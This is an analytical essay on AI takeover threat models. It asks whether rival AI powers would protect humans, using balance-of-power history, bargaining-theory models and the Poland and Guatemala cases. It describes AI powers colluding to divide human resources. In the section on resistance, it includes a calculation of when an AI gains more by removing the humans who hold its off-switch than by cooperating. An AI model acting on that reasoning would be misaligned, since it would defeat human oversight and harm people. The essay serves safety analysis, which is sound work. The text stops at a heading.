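# What position would humans hold among rival AI powers? Five analogies and what each predicts

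## The argument to be judged and the five positions humans might hold

A balance of power exists when no actor can dominate the rest, because the others can combine against it. The idea comes from international relations. No world government protects a state from its neighbours, so a state that fears a stronger neighbour looks for allies who fear the same one. If enough of them stay allied, the strong state has little to gain by attacking, and weak states keep an independence they could not have defended alone.

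The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the classic account in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He defined the balance as an arrangement in which no one ruler can predominate and "prescribe laws to the others". He recommended maintaining it through confederacies, in which less powerful states join the weaker side, and he praised England for doing this between Austria and France. He preferred this to making states equally strong, because trade, industry and military skill would soon upset any equality. He also knew that balances fail. Rome's neighbours never joined forces against it and fell one after another, and Vattel thought many princes of his own time were helping a power that would one day absorb them.

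Some writers on AI hope for a similar balance among AI powers. An AI power, here, is an AI system, or a group of systems acting as one, strong enough that rivals must reckon with it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. There are several AI powers, and none of them can dominate the rest.
2. Each would lose a great deal if another became dominant.
3. So whenever one grows too strong, the others combine to stop it.
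4. Therefore humans are safe from all of them.

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary balance-of-power reasoning, but step 4 does not follow from them. The coalition in step 3 forms in response to a rival's growing strength, and harm to humans is a different event. An AI power might ruin the places where people live, for instance through pollution, without getting stronger. Two AI powers might divide everything humans own equally without changing the balance between them, or they might harm people while fighting each other. Step 4 needs the added premise that harming humans would give some other AI power that is able to intervene a reason to do so. Whether that is true depends on what position humans hold in the system.

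The old doctrine has the same gap. Friedrich von Gentz, a Prussian diplomat, wrote in 1806 that in a true balance no state can violate the independence or essential rights of another "without effective resistance from some quarter". His condition is much stronger than Vattel's. Between 1772 and 1795 Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves until no Polish state remained. An agreement to divide a third party instead of fighting over it is called a partition. None of the three powers came to dominate the other two, so Vattel's condition held among them, but Gentz's failed. Someone who shows that AI powers would balance in Vattel's sense, and concludes that humans are safe, has assumed Gentz's condition without arguing for it.

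Even Gentz's version covers only states. The encyclopedia article *Balance of Power* describes the eighteenth-century balance as one among similar entities, "the recognized powers", all weighed by their actual or potential military power. The doctrine had no place for a people outside that group.

### Who argues for safety in numbers, and who doubts it

The usual alternative to a balance is a single dominant AI. The AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts the two in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). If one AI takes over everything, the outcome depends on whether its makers have aligned it, that is, given it aims that suit humans. If they succeed, people live under something close to a benevolent god. If they fail, the AI kills everyone and uses their atoms for something else. Millidge calls a world of many AIs "AI polytheism". In that world, the outcome depends much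 less on the aims of any one AI and more on how the AIs deal with one another.

In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein make the most careful case for preferring many AI powers to one. Suppose, they write, that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a one-in-ten chance that it shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on the human side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to survive in the second case. They add that humans might have influence even if most of the AIs do not share their values, because small states often have influence as members of coalitions.

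The ten percent example assumes that each AI's chance of being loyal to humans is independent of the others' and that it is enough for a tenth of them to be loyal. Both assumptions may well be false. Developers train their systems by similar methods on similar data, so a flaw in a common method could turn up in all of them, and a hundred AIs would then be closer to one draw than to a hundred independent draws. By the same law of large numbers, nine tenths of the AIs would have no loyalty to humans, and the example doesn't cover how that majority would treat the minority's human friends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that a "critical mass" of aligned AIs is needed, but they give no figure. They also concede that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty" in a long war between AIs, and they call their preference for many AIs tentative.

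The coalition point compares humans to small states, which are members of the system, so it assumes the missing premise that humans would be members too.

Most of the draft concerns step 1, whether several AI powers would exist at all. The authors compare three lengths of time: the lag *L* between the first AI and the second, the time *A* that the first needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the time *D* that the second needs to prepare a defence. Both AIs also need some time to become capable of either, but the model sets this equal for the two, so it cancels. One AI ends up alone whenever

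*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the lag averages 60 units of time, attack takes 6 and defence takes 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 and attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, provisionally, that defence will probably take longer than attack and that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner, so by their estimate, the outcome they prefer is unlikely unless people work for it.

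*Could a company overpower nations* raises a similar worry about companies. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is slow, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead could put one company's systems far ahead of everyone else's. People would then have to rely on that company's own AI to defend them against its AI.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, argues from political history. Naam calls the two futures "Singleton" and "Plural". In the plural one, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and the resulting checks and balances provide safety. Naam expects accidents and malicious use, but accepts them in order to avoid concentrated power, which he counts among the causes of the last century's worst catastrophes. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is different. Rod Deyo, in a comment under Naam's essay, replied that diversity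 is not good in itself, and asked readers to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That seems right, but the bigger difficulty with the historical record is that its plural societies consisted of humans, and those who did well in them were mostly those who counted as members.

A third route to the same conclusion does not depend on membership. In the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) imagines AIs that care nothing for humans. One sets out to exterminate humanity, and another interferes because it calculates that the extermination would benefit its rival more than itself. Wu adds that AIs might be too busy with one another to attack humans, who could use the time to recover some strength. This is the purest form of the safety-in-numbers argument because it does not require any AI to like or respect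 humans. It is fragile, though, because the second AI has no reason to interfere if the extermination would benefit both AIs equally, or neither. In Wu's worst case, humans are enslaved while they are useful and then shut out of power "just like dinosaurs".

These writers mostly argue that many AI powers would be safer than one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explicitly compares the dangers of many AIs (weapons technology spreading to more hands, repeated takeover attempts, failures to coordinate) with those of one (values locked in forever, corruption at the top, a single point of failure), and concludes that many may be the lesser evil. Step 4 is a stronger claim, because a reader can agree that many would be safer than one and still expect humans to fare badly.

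The doubters dispute different steps. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) says that the strategy of playing AIs against each other is hard to formalise, because that would require specifying what every AI gains or loses under every combination of choices. The paper instead conjectures that if even one of several AIs has no reason to refrain from seizing power, it could destabilise the whole system. This bears on steps 1 and 3. The paper also raises the possibility that the AIs collude against humans, and other sceptics expect AI powers to make agreements that leave humans out. Those objections bear on step 4 and would hold even if the balance among the AIs were perfectly stable.

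### AIs that people direct and AIs with aims of their own

Naam is writing about AIs that people control, whereas the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define theirs as strategic and power-seeking and assume that they act on their own. Much confusion comes from using evidence about AIs that people control to defend a balance of power among AIs that act on their own.

If people direct the AI powers, a government or company with a strong AI is part of one, and the question of what position humans would hold applies to everyone else: citizens, customers, foreigners and countries with no strong AI of their own. The people in charge also have bodies, families and laws to think about. Nuclear deterrence worked, to the extent that it did, on leaders who could expect to die in the war they were avoiding, so it is better evidence about AIs controlled by such leaders, where it is decent, than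 about AIs no one controls, where it is poor. If AIs pursue their own aims, all humans are outside the AI powers, including the people who built the AIs.

The first case holds in December 2026. People direct the strongest systems, though imperfectly, and the rivalry is between companies and between governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be aligned. If the systems begin to act on their own aims, the second case will replace the first, perhaps gradually, as people hand over more decisions. Anyone who argues for safety in numbers should say which case they mean.

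### Five positions

A position is the kind of actor or thing humans would be among AI powers. The main candidate positions differ in whether the powers bargain with humans, whether they recognise human rights as binding, and whether one power rules or sponsors humans.

| Position | Do the powers bargain with humans? | Do they recognise human rights as binding? | Does one power rule or sponsor humans? |
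|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrecognised people | Yes, when it suits them | No | No |
| Subjects | No; outsiders deal with the ruler | Outsiders leave this to the ruler | Yes, one rules |
| Client | Yes, often through the patron | Only as far as the patron insists | Yes, one sponsors |
| Contested resource | No | No | Not securely; several want control |

A small state is weak, but the powers recognise it as a member with rights of its own, as Europe's great powers recognised Switzerland. An unrecognised people also acts and bargains for itself, but the powers do not treat its rights as binding. Many Native American nations, for example, made alliances and signed treaties with rival European empires, which set the treaties aside when it suited them.

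Subjects live under the rule of one power, and the other powers regard their treatment as that power's own affair. A client is a weak actor that one power protects because it has a stake in that actor, as the United States does in South Korea. Some people hope a personal AI would protect its user in this way. A contested resource, such as an oil field, is something the powers want to use or hold but do not bargain with. Oil fields sometimes survive wars intact because both sides want the oil.

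Two more terms apply to every position in the table. An actor's *weight* is how much its support or resistance changes what the powers can achieve. An actor has *standing* if the powers treat their rules as applying to it. The Native American nations often had considerable weight but almost no standing, so they had little to protect them once the empires needed fewer allies. Different groups of humans could also hold different positions. The owners of an AI company might be clients of its systems while the rest of humanity holds a worse position.

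Each position is an analogy, and analogies are easy to find, since humans resemble small states in some ways and oil fields in others. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), distinguished the resemblances between two things from the causal relations within each, and held that an analogy supports a prediction only if the resemblances are part of those causal relations. Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), asks for an explicit account of how the features of the known case produced its outcome, and for some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case. Vattel describes how France helped the Protestant princes of Germany against the emperor Charles V in the sixteenth century. The princes were weaker than the emperor and in danger from him, as humans might be among AI powers, but weakness and danger were not enough to bring French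 help. On Vattel's account, France acted to protect itself, because an emperor who had subdued the princes would have threatened the liberty of all Europe. The case is good evidence for human safety only if an AI power that subdued humans would become more dangerous to the other AI powers.

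## A simple model of when two rivals leave a third party alone

Poland's neighbours divided it without fighting one another, and a standard model of war helps to explain how rivals can do that. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to reach the same settlement without fighting.

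Suppose two sides dispute $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. More generally, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to the two sides as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

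*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Because war costs both sides something, this range always exists. Fearon calls it the bargaining range. It gets wider if the sides dislike risk.

On this account, wars happen when something prevents the sides from finding a split in the range or from trusting each other to keep to it. Each may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. If both are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80. Or one side may expect the other to break the deal after growing stronger.

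### Humans as the prize

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AI and humanity, so humans bargain for themselves and can expect a share. Goldstein considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power, because bargaining theory isn't needed to explain what happens when one side is vastly stronger. If AI powers are much stronger than humans, they may bargain only with each other, and what humans hold becomes the $100 being divided. Similarly, Fearon notes that before the age of nationalism, princes often "bought, sold, and partitioned land", and the people living on it had little say.

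Suppose two equally strong AI powers both want the land, energy, factories and computers held by the humans outside them. The whole prize is worth 100 to each power, and each loses 20 if they go to war. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 30 to each on average. Both powers do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than 30, and an equal split gives each 50.

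That condition does not depend on what humans want. Fear between the powers doesn't help humans either. If each power would lose 40 in a war instead of 20, fighting is worth only 10, and both powers would accept a wider range of splits. In this model, then, a more ruinous war makes it easier for the powers to agree on a division of human possessions, even though people sometimes find it reassuring that a war between AI powers would ruin both.

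### Adding the option of leaving humans alone

So far the powers can only fight or divide. To give them a third option, the model needs three more terms for each power:

- *t* is what it gains by leaving humans alone and trading with them.
- *r* is what human resistance would cost it.
- *s* is the cost of setting a precedent that another power could later turn on it.

An equal partition pays each power 50 − *r* − *s*, and leaving humans alone pays it *t*. The powers therefore leave humans alone when

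*t* + *r* + *s* ≥ 50.

Suppose first that humans have little to sell (*t* = 10), can do little damage (*r* = 5), and are so unlike the AI powers that neither power fears being next (*s* = 0). Each power gets 45 from partition and 10 from leaving humans alone, so they divide what humans hold. Now let *t* = 30, *r* = 10 and *s* = 15. Each power gets 25 from partition and 30 from leaving humans alone, so both narrowly prefer to leave them alone. Without the fear of precedent, each would get 40 from partition and humans would lose everything, even though they were just as useful and just as able to resist.

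The numbers are only illustrative, and *r* in particular is a simplification. Humans' ability to hurt an AI power can deter an attack, but it can also be the reason for one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* compares what a single AI earns by cooperating, at the risk that humans shut it down, with what it earns after a takeover that always succeeds. Suppose an AI values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous step's and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at every step. If it cooperates, it can expect about 50 times its reward per step. If it takes over, it gets 99 times that reward, minus whatever it loses in the takeover. It therefore does better by confronting humans unless it would lose more than about 49 steps' reward in doing so. Barricades and sabotage after an invasion belong in *r*, but an off-switch is different because it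 also gives the AI something to gain by getting rid of the people who hold it.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson gives a reason to think that partition would yield less than 50. If people can move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much drives them away and loses what they would have produced, so competition for people restrains each AI. Even without rivals, a patient AI would take only part of what humans make, because people who keep nothing produce less. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only when humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

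This argument counts against the assumption that a power would take everything it could from its half, which suggests that humans could survive a partition. It is weaker evidence that they could avoid one. Two powers that can agree on a border can also agree to close it, or to send back anyone who crosses. A patient power that keeps people productive so it can keep taking from them has still annexed them, and Thompson finds that human welfare gets worse with each advantage humans lose.

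### When one power tries to take everything

Instead of sharing, one power might seize the whole prize. That pays it 100 − *r* − *s* − *d*, where *d* is the loss that the other power inflicts in response. This is the term that most arguments for safety in numbers rely on. Leaving humans alone is at least as good as seizing everything when

*t* + *r* + *s* + *d* ≥ 100.

In the first example, seizure yields 95 − *d* and leaving humans alone yields 10, so *d* must exceed 85 to deter seizure. In the second, seizure yields 75 − *d* and leaving humans alone yields 30, so *d* only has to exceed 45.

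A rough calculation shows how demanding the first figure is. Suppose the other power responds by fighting for the whole prize, with an even chance of winning. On average the seizer loses half the prize and pays 20 for the war, so *d* is 70. That protects humans in the second example. In the first, seizure still pays 25, which is more than the 10 from leaving humans alone. For *d* to exceed 85, the seizer would have to lose more than 65 percent of such wars, so a rival of merely equal strength would not deter it. (The calculation keeps *r* at 5 whether a power takes half or all. If resistance to a full seizure cost twice as much, *d* would still have to exceed 80.)

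*Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers* (Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. Three states lie in a row, with aggressive states at the ends and a passive one in the middle. The end states cannot reach each other until one of them takes the middle, and then the other may attack. The middle state is certain to survive only if any state that took it would be attacked and would fight at a disadvantage. Its survival is not guaranteed if taking it makes the conqueror better at war.

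Doğan and colleagues also ran the model on 60,000 combinations of values. In 25 percent of them, the end states left the middle state alone. In 43 percent, at least one end state attacked the middle state and it was destroyed, but the end states did not then fight each other. In the remaining 32 percent, the middle state's destruction led to a war that only one end state survived. These shares depend on which values the researchers chose, so they are not probabilities. All the runs assumed that taking the middle makes later fighting harder for the state that took it, which favours the middle state.

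For AI powers the opposite assumption seems more natural, since whoever seized humanity's power stations and computers would probably become stronger. This is a problem for the argument that rivals would combine against a power that grows too strong, because the gain that alarms a rival also makes the power that seized it harder to defeat. The rival would have to act before that power could use what it had seized.

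### Why sharing removes the deterrent

If the two powers agree to share, neither punishes the other, so *d* doesn't affect what each gains. In the first example, whether *d* is 85 or 500, neither power would dare to seize everything, but each would still gain 35 by agreeing to divide it. A seizure that has already happened may also end in division. By Fearon's reasoning, a seizer and a rival about to go to war would both rather split the prize than fight over it.

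Rivalry therefore protects humans only in some cases. If *t* + *r* + *s* is 100 or more, even an AI power with no rivals would leave them alone. If the sum is between 50 and 100, a second power can save them, because an equal partition doesn't pay and a large enough *d* protects them from seizure. If the sum is below 50, a second power can save them only as long as the two powers fail to make a deal. Showing that AI powers would stop one another from seizing what humans hold establishes that *d* is large, but it is not evidence about partition.

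Below 50, then, human safety depends on how well the powers can make and keep agreements. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system of states less stable. In Wagner's model, a threatened state is safer partly because its attackers cannot stop one another from taking advantage while they divide it. AI powers might be better than states at making promises they cannot break, for example by letting one another inspect the programs they run. Such promises would help keep the peace among them but endanger any third party they wanted to divide.

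Niou and Ordeshook (1990) reach a happier result in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, which describes a world with no outside enforcement where a balance of power keeps every state sovereign. They compare this world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics. But every state in it has resources, which also measure its ability to overcome an opponent, so a threatened state is one of the players. Wagner notes that, if the rules allowed it, such a state could lose less by giving one attacker just enough to bring that attacker up to half of the system's resources. A third party that is only a prize can't make that offer, so anyone applying Niou and Ordeshook's result to humans first needs to show that humans would have enough weight to be players.

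### How the five positions change the terms

Each position that humans might hold affects different terms:

| Position | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Small state | Raises *s*, because attacking one recognised member is a precedent for attacking others |
| Unrecognised people | Can raise *t* and *r*, but leaves *s* close to zero |
| Subjects | Lowers *d*, because other powers stay out; *t* and *r* for the ruling power matter most |
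| Client | Raises *t* for the patron, and raises *d* for any other power that attacks |
| Contested resource | Leaves *t*, *r* and *s* close to zero, so that only *d* protects it |

In the client's case, the two powers no longer have the same stake in humans. Suppose *t* + *r* + *s* is 60 for the patron and 15 for the other power. The patron would refuse an equal split, but it would accept 70 of the 100, and the other power would still be better off with 30 than leaving humans alone. So a patron that prefers its clients alive and free to half of their property might still agree to a partition. If the powers can adjust their shares, some partition suits them both unless their two sums add up to at least 100. Against a rival whose sum is 15, the patron's would have to be at least 85.

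### Limits of the model

The model has only two players. With more powers, an equal partition gives each a smaller share. Among seven, each share would be about 14, so even the humans of the first example, with a sum of 15, would be worth leaving alone by a small margin. This is a reason to prefer many AI powers to two, but it is weaker than it looks, because seven powers would also have to share the trade with humans, which lowers *t* for each. Two of the seven could also still divide everything between themselves if the other five could not stop them.

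More players can also make agreement harder. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, reports that military disputes between states turn into wars about 15 percent of the time when more than two states are involved, and about 2 percent when there are two. In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a policy. Sometimes there is no policy that all three prefer to war, even if they know everything about one another and never break a promise, because each state has two possible opponents to consider. If the states are instead dividing goods they can share, an acceptable division still exists. So a third AI power might well join in dividing human land and computers, but it could prevent a deal on policy, such as whether humans may go on building AI.

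The model also assumes that both powers know how strong they are and what everything is worth. Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI's strength is hard to judge. For instance, test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and there are no past wars to learn from. Goldstein writes about conflict between AI and humans, but these reasons apply between AI powers too. If both powers are too optimistic about their chances of winning, they may find no split that both prefer to fighting. Humans would then escape partition, but they might be caught in a war over what they own.

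Partition would also fail if the powers could not divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, since the sides can pay compensation, bring in other issues or take turns. Mafia bosses, for example, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Energy and computer chips are easier to divide than most things states have fought over, so humans should not expect much protection from indivisibility.

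Finally, the model holds power constant. Fearon's 1996 draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, lets the territory each state gains add to its strength in the next round. If strength grows smoothly with territory, the states avoid war, but where small gains greatly change the odds of winning one, the weaker state loses nearly everything, one concession at a time. If crossing some line, such as a river, brings a sudden jump in strength, war can break out. An AI power that foresaw either outcome might refuse a partition that looked fair today, which would give humans some protection.

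Power can also shift between the AI powers and humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) uses a bargaining model with a single AI. As that AI becomes more capable, it needs less of what humans supply, and the damage humans can do falls relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes both trends and does not derive them, but if they hold, *t* and *r* both shrink over time. In the second example, where humans were safe, a fall in *t* from 30 to 24 brings the sum down to 49. The two powers would then gain by dividing people they had previously left alone, even though neither had changed its aims.

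## Test one: do humans have weight that AI powers must reckon with?

Either standing or weight can protect a small state from much stronger neighbours. Anyone who claims that humans would have weight should be able to name an AI power that would achieve less if humans stopped working for it, trading with it or taking its side, and estimate how much less.

The case for human weight usually starts with trade. In June 2025 the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, interviewed Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib asked why the United States does not seize Guatemala's natural resources, given that Guatemala's army could not stop it. His answer was that seizure would cost something, Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee, and both sides expect the trade to continue. If he is right, a weak party can be safe beside a strong one that it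 could never defeat, even if nobody else would come to its aid. (Guive Assadi's argument that AIs would uphold property rights concerns standing instead.)

### How trade could make an attack unprofitable

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn this idea into a model. They imagine AIs with roughly human-level abilities and goals that only partly match what humans want. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. The owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it whenever it pursues its own goals, so the AI has a reason to strike first. Each side can attack the other or ignore it:

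| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI gets more by attacking, whatever humans do. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for humans, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

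A treaty against attacking would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose the more modest step of letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans could then sell an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine, and a court could step in if either side cheated. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

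Even then, a side that expects an attack does better to attack. Trade makes peace better for both sides, but each also has to believe that the other sees it that way. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AIs, would be a convincing signal.

They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and write that including it would in general just require more trades. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. For trade to win, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per trade. AIs and humans who traded thousands of times a day might easily meet that condition, but it would be harder to meet if the trades that mattered were large and rare.

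A risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting, and rival AI powers create such a risk. The article does not cover this because it treats all AIs as a single player. Suppose one AI power is willing to trade with humans forever but sees that its rival is about to seize them. It will lose the trade anyway, so it may as well demand a share. In the model, one patient AI is enough for peace, but with several AI powers, each must also trust the others to be patient or be able to stop them.

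Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence about humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, for example, and one review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This is reasonable evidence that trade restrains people who might otherwise fight. But those people could do roughly the same kinds of work, and none could replace their trading partners with copies of themselves.

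### Whether humans would have anything to sell

At first, humans would own nearly everything AIs might want to buy, including land, power stations and computers. Salib and Goldstein point out that this gives humans something to trade only until AIs own those resources. After that, trade would depend on human labour. They think labour could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less than others do by doing that job.

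Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she could bill $500 for that time. Betty needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her, even though Alice is better at tax returns. In the interview, Salib raises Alice's rate to $2,000 an hour, which increases her savings to $700. A more capable partner can therefore gain more from trade.

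Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so something else has to limit what it does. If AIs are short of chips, they may want to hire humans to look after their machines, because humans do not need chips to live. If they are short of energy, humans compete with them for it, and an AI that can do the same work with less energy than a human has no reason to keep the human fed. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case the AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

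Filan objected that workers can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. In the example, Alice would pay at most $500, but nothing sets a minimum. If thousands of accountants wanted the work, Betty might get $5. Salib agreed that a large oversupply of labour could push wages almost to zero, and that people would then die.

Filan also objected that humans might be too slow to be worth dealing with. Even sweeping around server racks could be hard to delegate if the racks were so finely optimised that the AI had to explain which parts to touch and with which broom. Suppose Alice needs 15 minutes to explain her finances to Betty. That time costs her $250 and brings the total cost of hiring Betty to $550, so Alice does better to fill in the return herself. If Alice's time were worth $2,000 an hour, she would still hire Betty, because that would cost her $800 instead of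 $1,000. But if explaining the job takes as long as doing it, she will never hire Betty, however much her time is worth.

Salib also conceded this possibility, which seems the more serious of the two. As AIs get faster, they need less time for a job, while the time a human needs to understand the instructions probably shrinks much less. So the progress that was supposed to make trade more valuable could also end it. An AI might leave the explaining to a cheaper system, but that system might be able to do the job itself.

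*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems are more like an invasive species than a predator, because developers design them to do the work that humans now do. A predator would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction, but a species that takes over another's place in an ecosystem doesn't need the one it replaces.

### What happened in Guatemala

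Guatemala is a difficult case for the idea that trade keeps a country safe. In 1952 its elected government, under President Jacobo Árbenz, passed a land reform that took uncultivated land from large estates. One of the owners was the United Fruit Company, an American firm, which was offered the value it had declared for tax. In June 1954 a few hundred exiles armed and organised by the CIA crossed the border from Honduras. The Guatemalan army could have beaten them, but its officers feared that American troops would follow and refused to fight. Árbenz resigned. The leader of the exiles, Carlos Castillo Armas, soon took power and reversed the land reform.

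The case partly supports Salib, whose claim was about seizing a country's resources. The United States did not annex Guatemala, and Guatemalans kept selling it coffee and bananas. But the United States was already by far Guatemala's largest trading partner in 1954, and that trade did not protect the government.

The model assumes that an attack ends trade, so patience is the better strategy. The coup took few resources, and trade continued afterwards, so the United States lost very little by attacking. Trade deters only attacks that would end it. An AI power might likewise replace the people who run a human government or company and go on buying human labour from their successors. Most people would then keep their jobs but lose their say in how they are governed.

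Rivalry between the great powers made Guatemala's position worse. Historians disagree about how much United Fruit's losses mattered to the Eisenhower administration, but it clearly feared a Soviet foothold in Central America. When Árbenz could not buy weapons from the United States, he bought some from Czechoslovakia, and their arrival in May 1954 strengthened that fear. The Soviet Union objected at the United Nations but did nothing that could have saved him. A small state that looks for a second patron may gain protection, or it may give the nearer power a reason to act before the protection arrives.

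### Weight through coalitions

Humans could also have weight because AI powers need allies against one another. In the simplest version of Niou and Ordeshook's theory, any coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the rest. A state is safe only if at least one coalition needs its resources to get past half. Niou and Ordeshook call a state that no coalition needs "inessential" and expect the other states to absorb it.

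Suppose two AI powers have 45 units of resources each and humans have 10. Neither power can win alone, but any two of the three actors can win together. Humans can give either power a winning total of 55, so they decide the outcome as often as either power does, with less than a quarter of its resources. Now suppose there are three AI powers with 30 units each, and humans still have 10. Any two AI powers can win with 60 and do not need humans, while one AI power with human help has only 40 and loses. Humans therefore never decide the outcome and have no weight, even though their resources have not changed.

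More AI powers can therefore mean less protection, but the effect is not steady:

| AI powers | Resources of each | Largest losing coalition of AI powers | The same coalition with humans | Can humans decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 55 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 40 | No |
| 4 | 22.5 | 45 | 55 | Yes |
| 5 | 18 | 36 | 46 | No |

An even number of equal AI powers can split into two equal sides, leaving the decision to humans, but a small odd number cannot. The result also depends on whether the powers are equal. If one of three grows to 41 and the other two fall to 24.5 each, humans matter again because they could lift the strongest power to 51. Wagner found that systems with a fixed total of resources can be stable with any number of actors from two to five, so the number of powers alone determines little in his model either. Someone who argues that humans are safer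 among many AI powers needs to say how strength would be distributed among those powers.

Being able to decide the outcome does not prevent the AI powers from combining against humans. It does make humans dangerous to divide. With two powers at 45, an exactly equal split of the human 10 gives each of them 50, and neither can defeat the other. If one gets 6 and the other 4, the first has 51 and can take everything. Both powers have reason to leave the 10 alone unless they can measure it very precisely. With three powers at 30, even one that took the whole 10 would have only 40, and the other two could still stop it with 60. They can divide human resources carelessly without endangering themselves. (In real wars a side with 51 percent of the resources often loses, so the danger grows gradually and not at a single line.)

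This assumes that humans are one actor that controls its own resources and can change sides. If half of humanity sided with one AI power and half with its rival, the two halves would cancel out. And if AI systems ran the factories and power grids that make up the human 10, those resources might in practice belong to whichever power ran them. Humans have coalition weight only if they can withhold what they own from one power and give it to another.

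### How Poland's neighbours divided it

Poland was a recognised state with a king, ambassadors and treaties, but in 1772 its neighbours took part of it to preserve the balance of power among themselves. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was prepared to fight to keep Russia from expanding along the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia pressed for a settlement in which all three would take Polish land instead. Russia gave up the gains that most alarmed Austria, and the three avoided a war. Poland lost about 30 percent of its territory and roughly a third of its people. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it connected Prussia's two main territories, and each power thought its own share good enough.

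Poland's position resembled that of humans among three AI powers with a weight of 30 each, because no coalition among its three neighbours needed Polish help. Its army had been legally limited to 24,000 men since 1717, and each neighbour had well over 100,000.

The Poles then tried to acquire some weight. In 1788 their parliament voted to raise an army of 100,000, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that gave the country a stronger government. Prussia was quarrelling with Austria and Russia, and in 1790 it signed an alliance promising to defend Poland. But within months it had settled its dispute with Austria. When Russia invaded in 1792 to undo the reforms, Prussia refused to help Poland, and the following year it joined Russia in a second partition. After a Polish uprising failed in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left.

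Prussia kept its promise for about as long as it needed Polish help. The reforms also seem to have hastened the end, since Russia preferred to attack before Poland became stronger. Small groups of humans who try to build their own defences among AI powers could face the same problem, because they would be easiest to attack while they are still arming.

One case cannot show how often weak states end this way. Many German states far smaller than Poland outlived it, but more than a hundred of them disappeared in 1803, when larger German states absorbed them as compensation for land lost to France. As with Poland, the powers settled a dispute among themselves with a weaker party's territory. The powers that took Poland and these German states did so despite having recognized them and signed treaties with them for generations.

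### Why weight may not last

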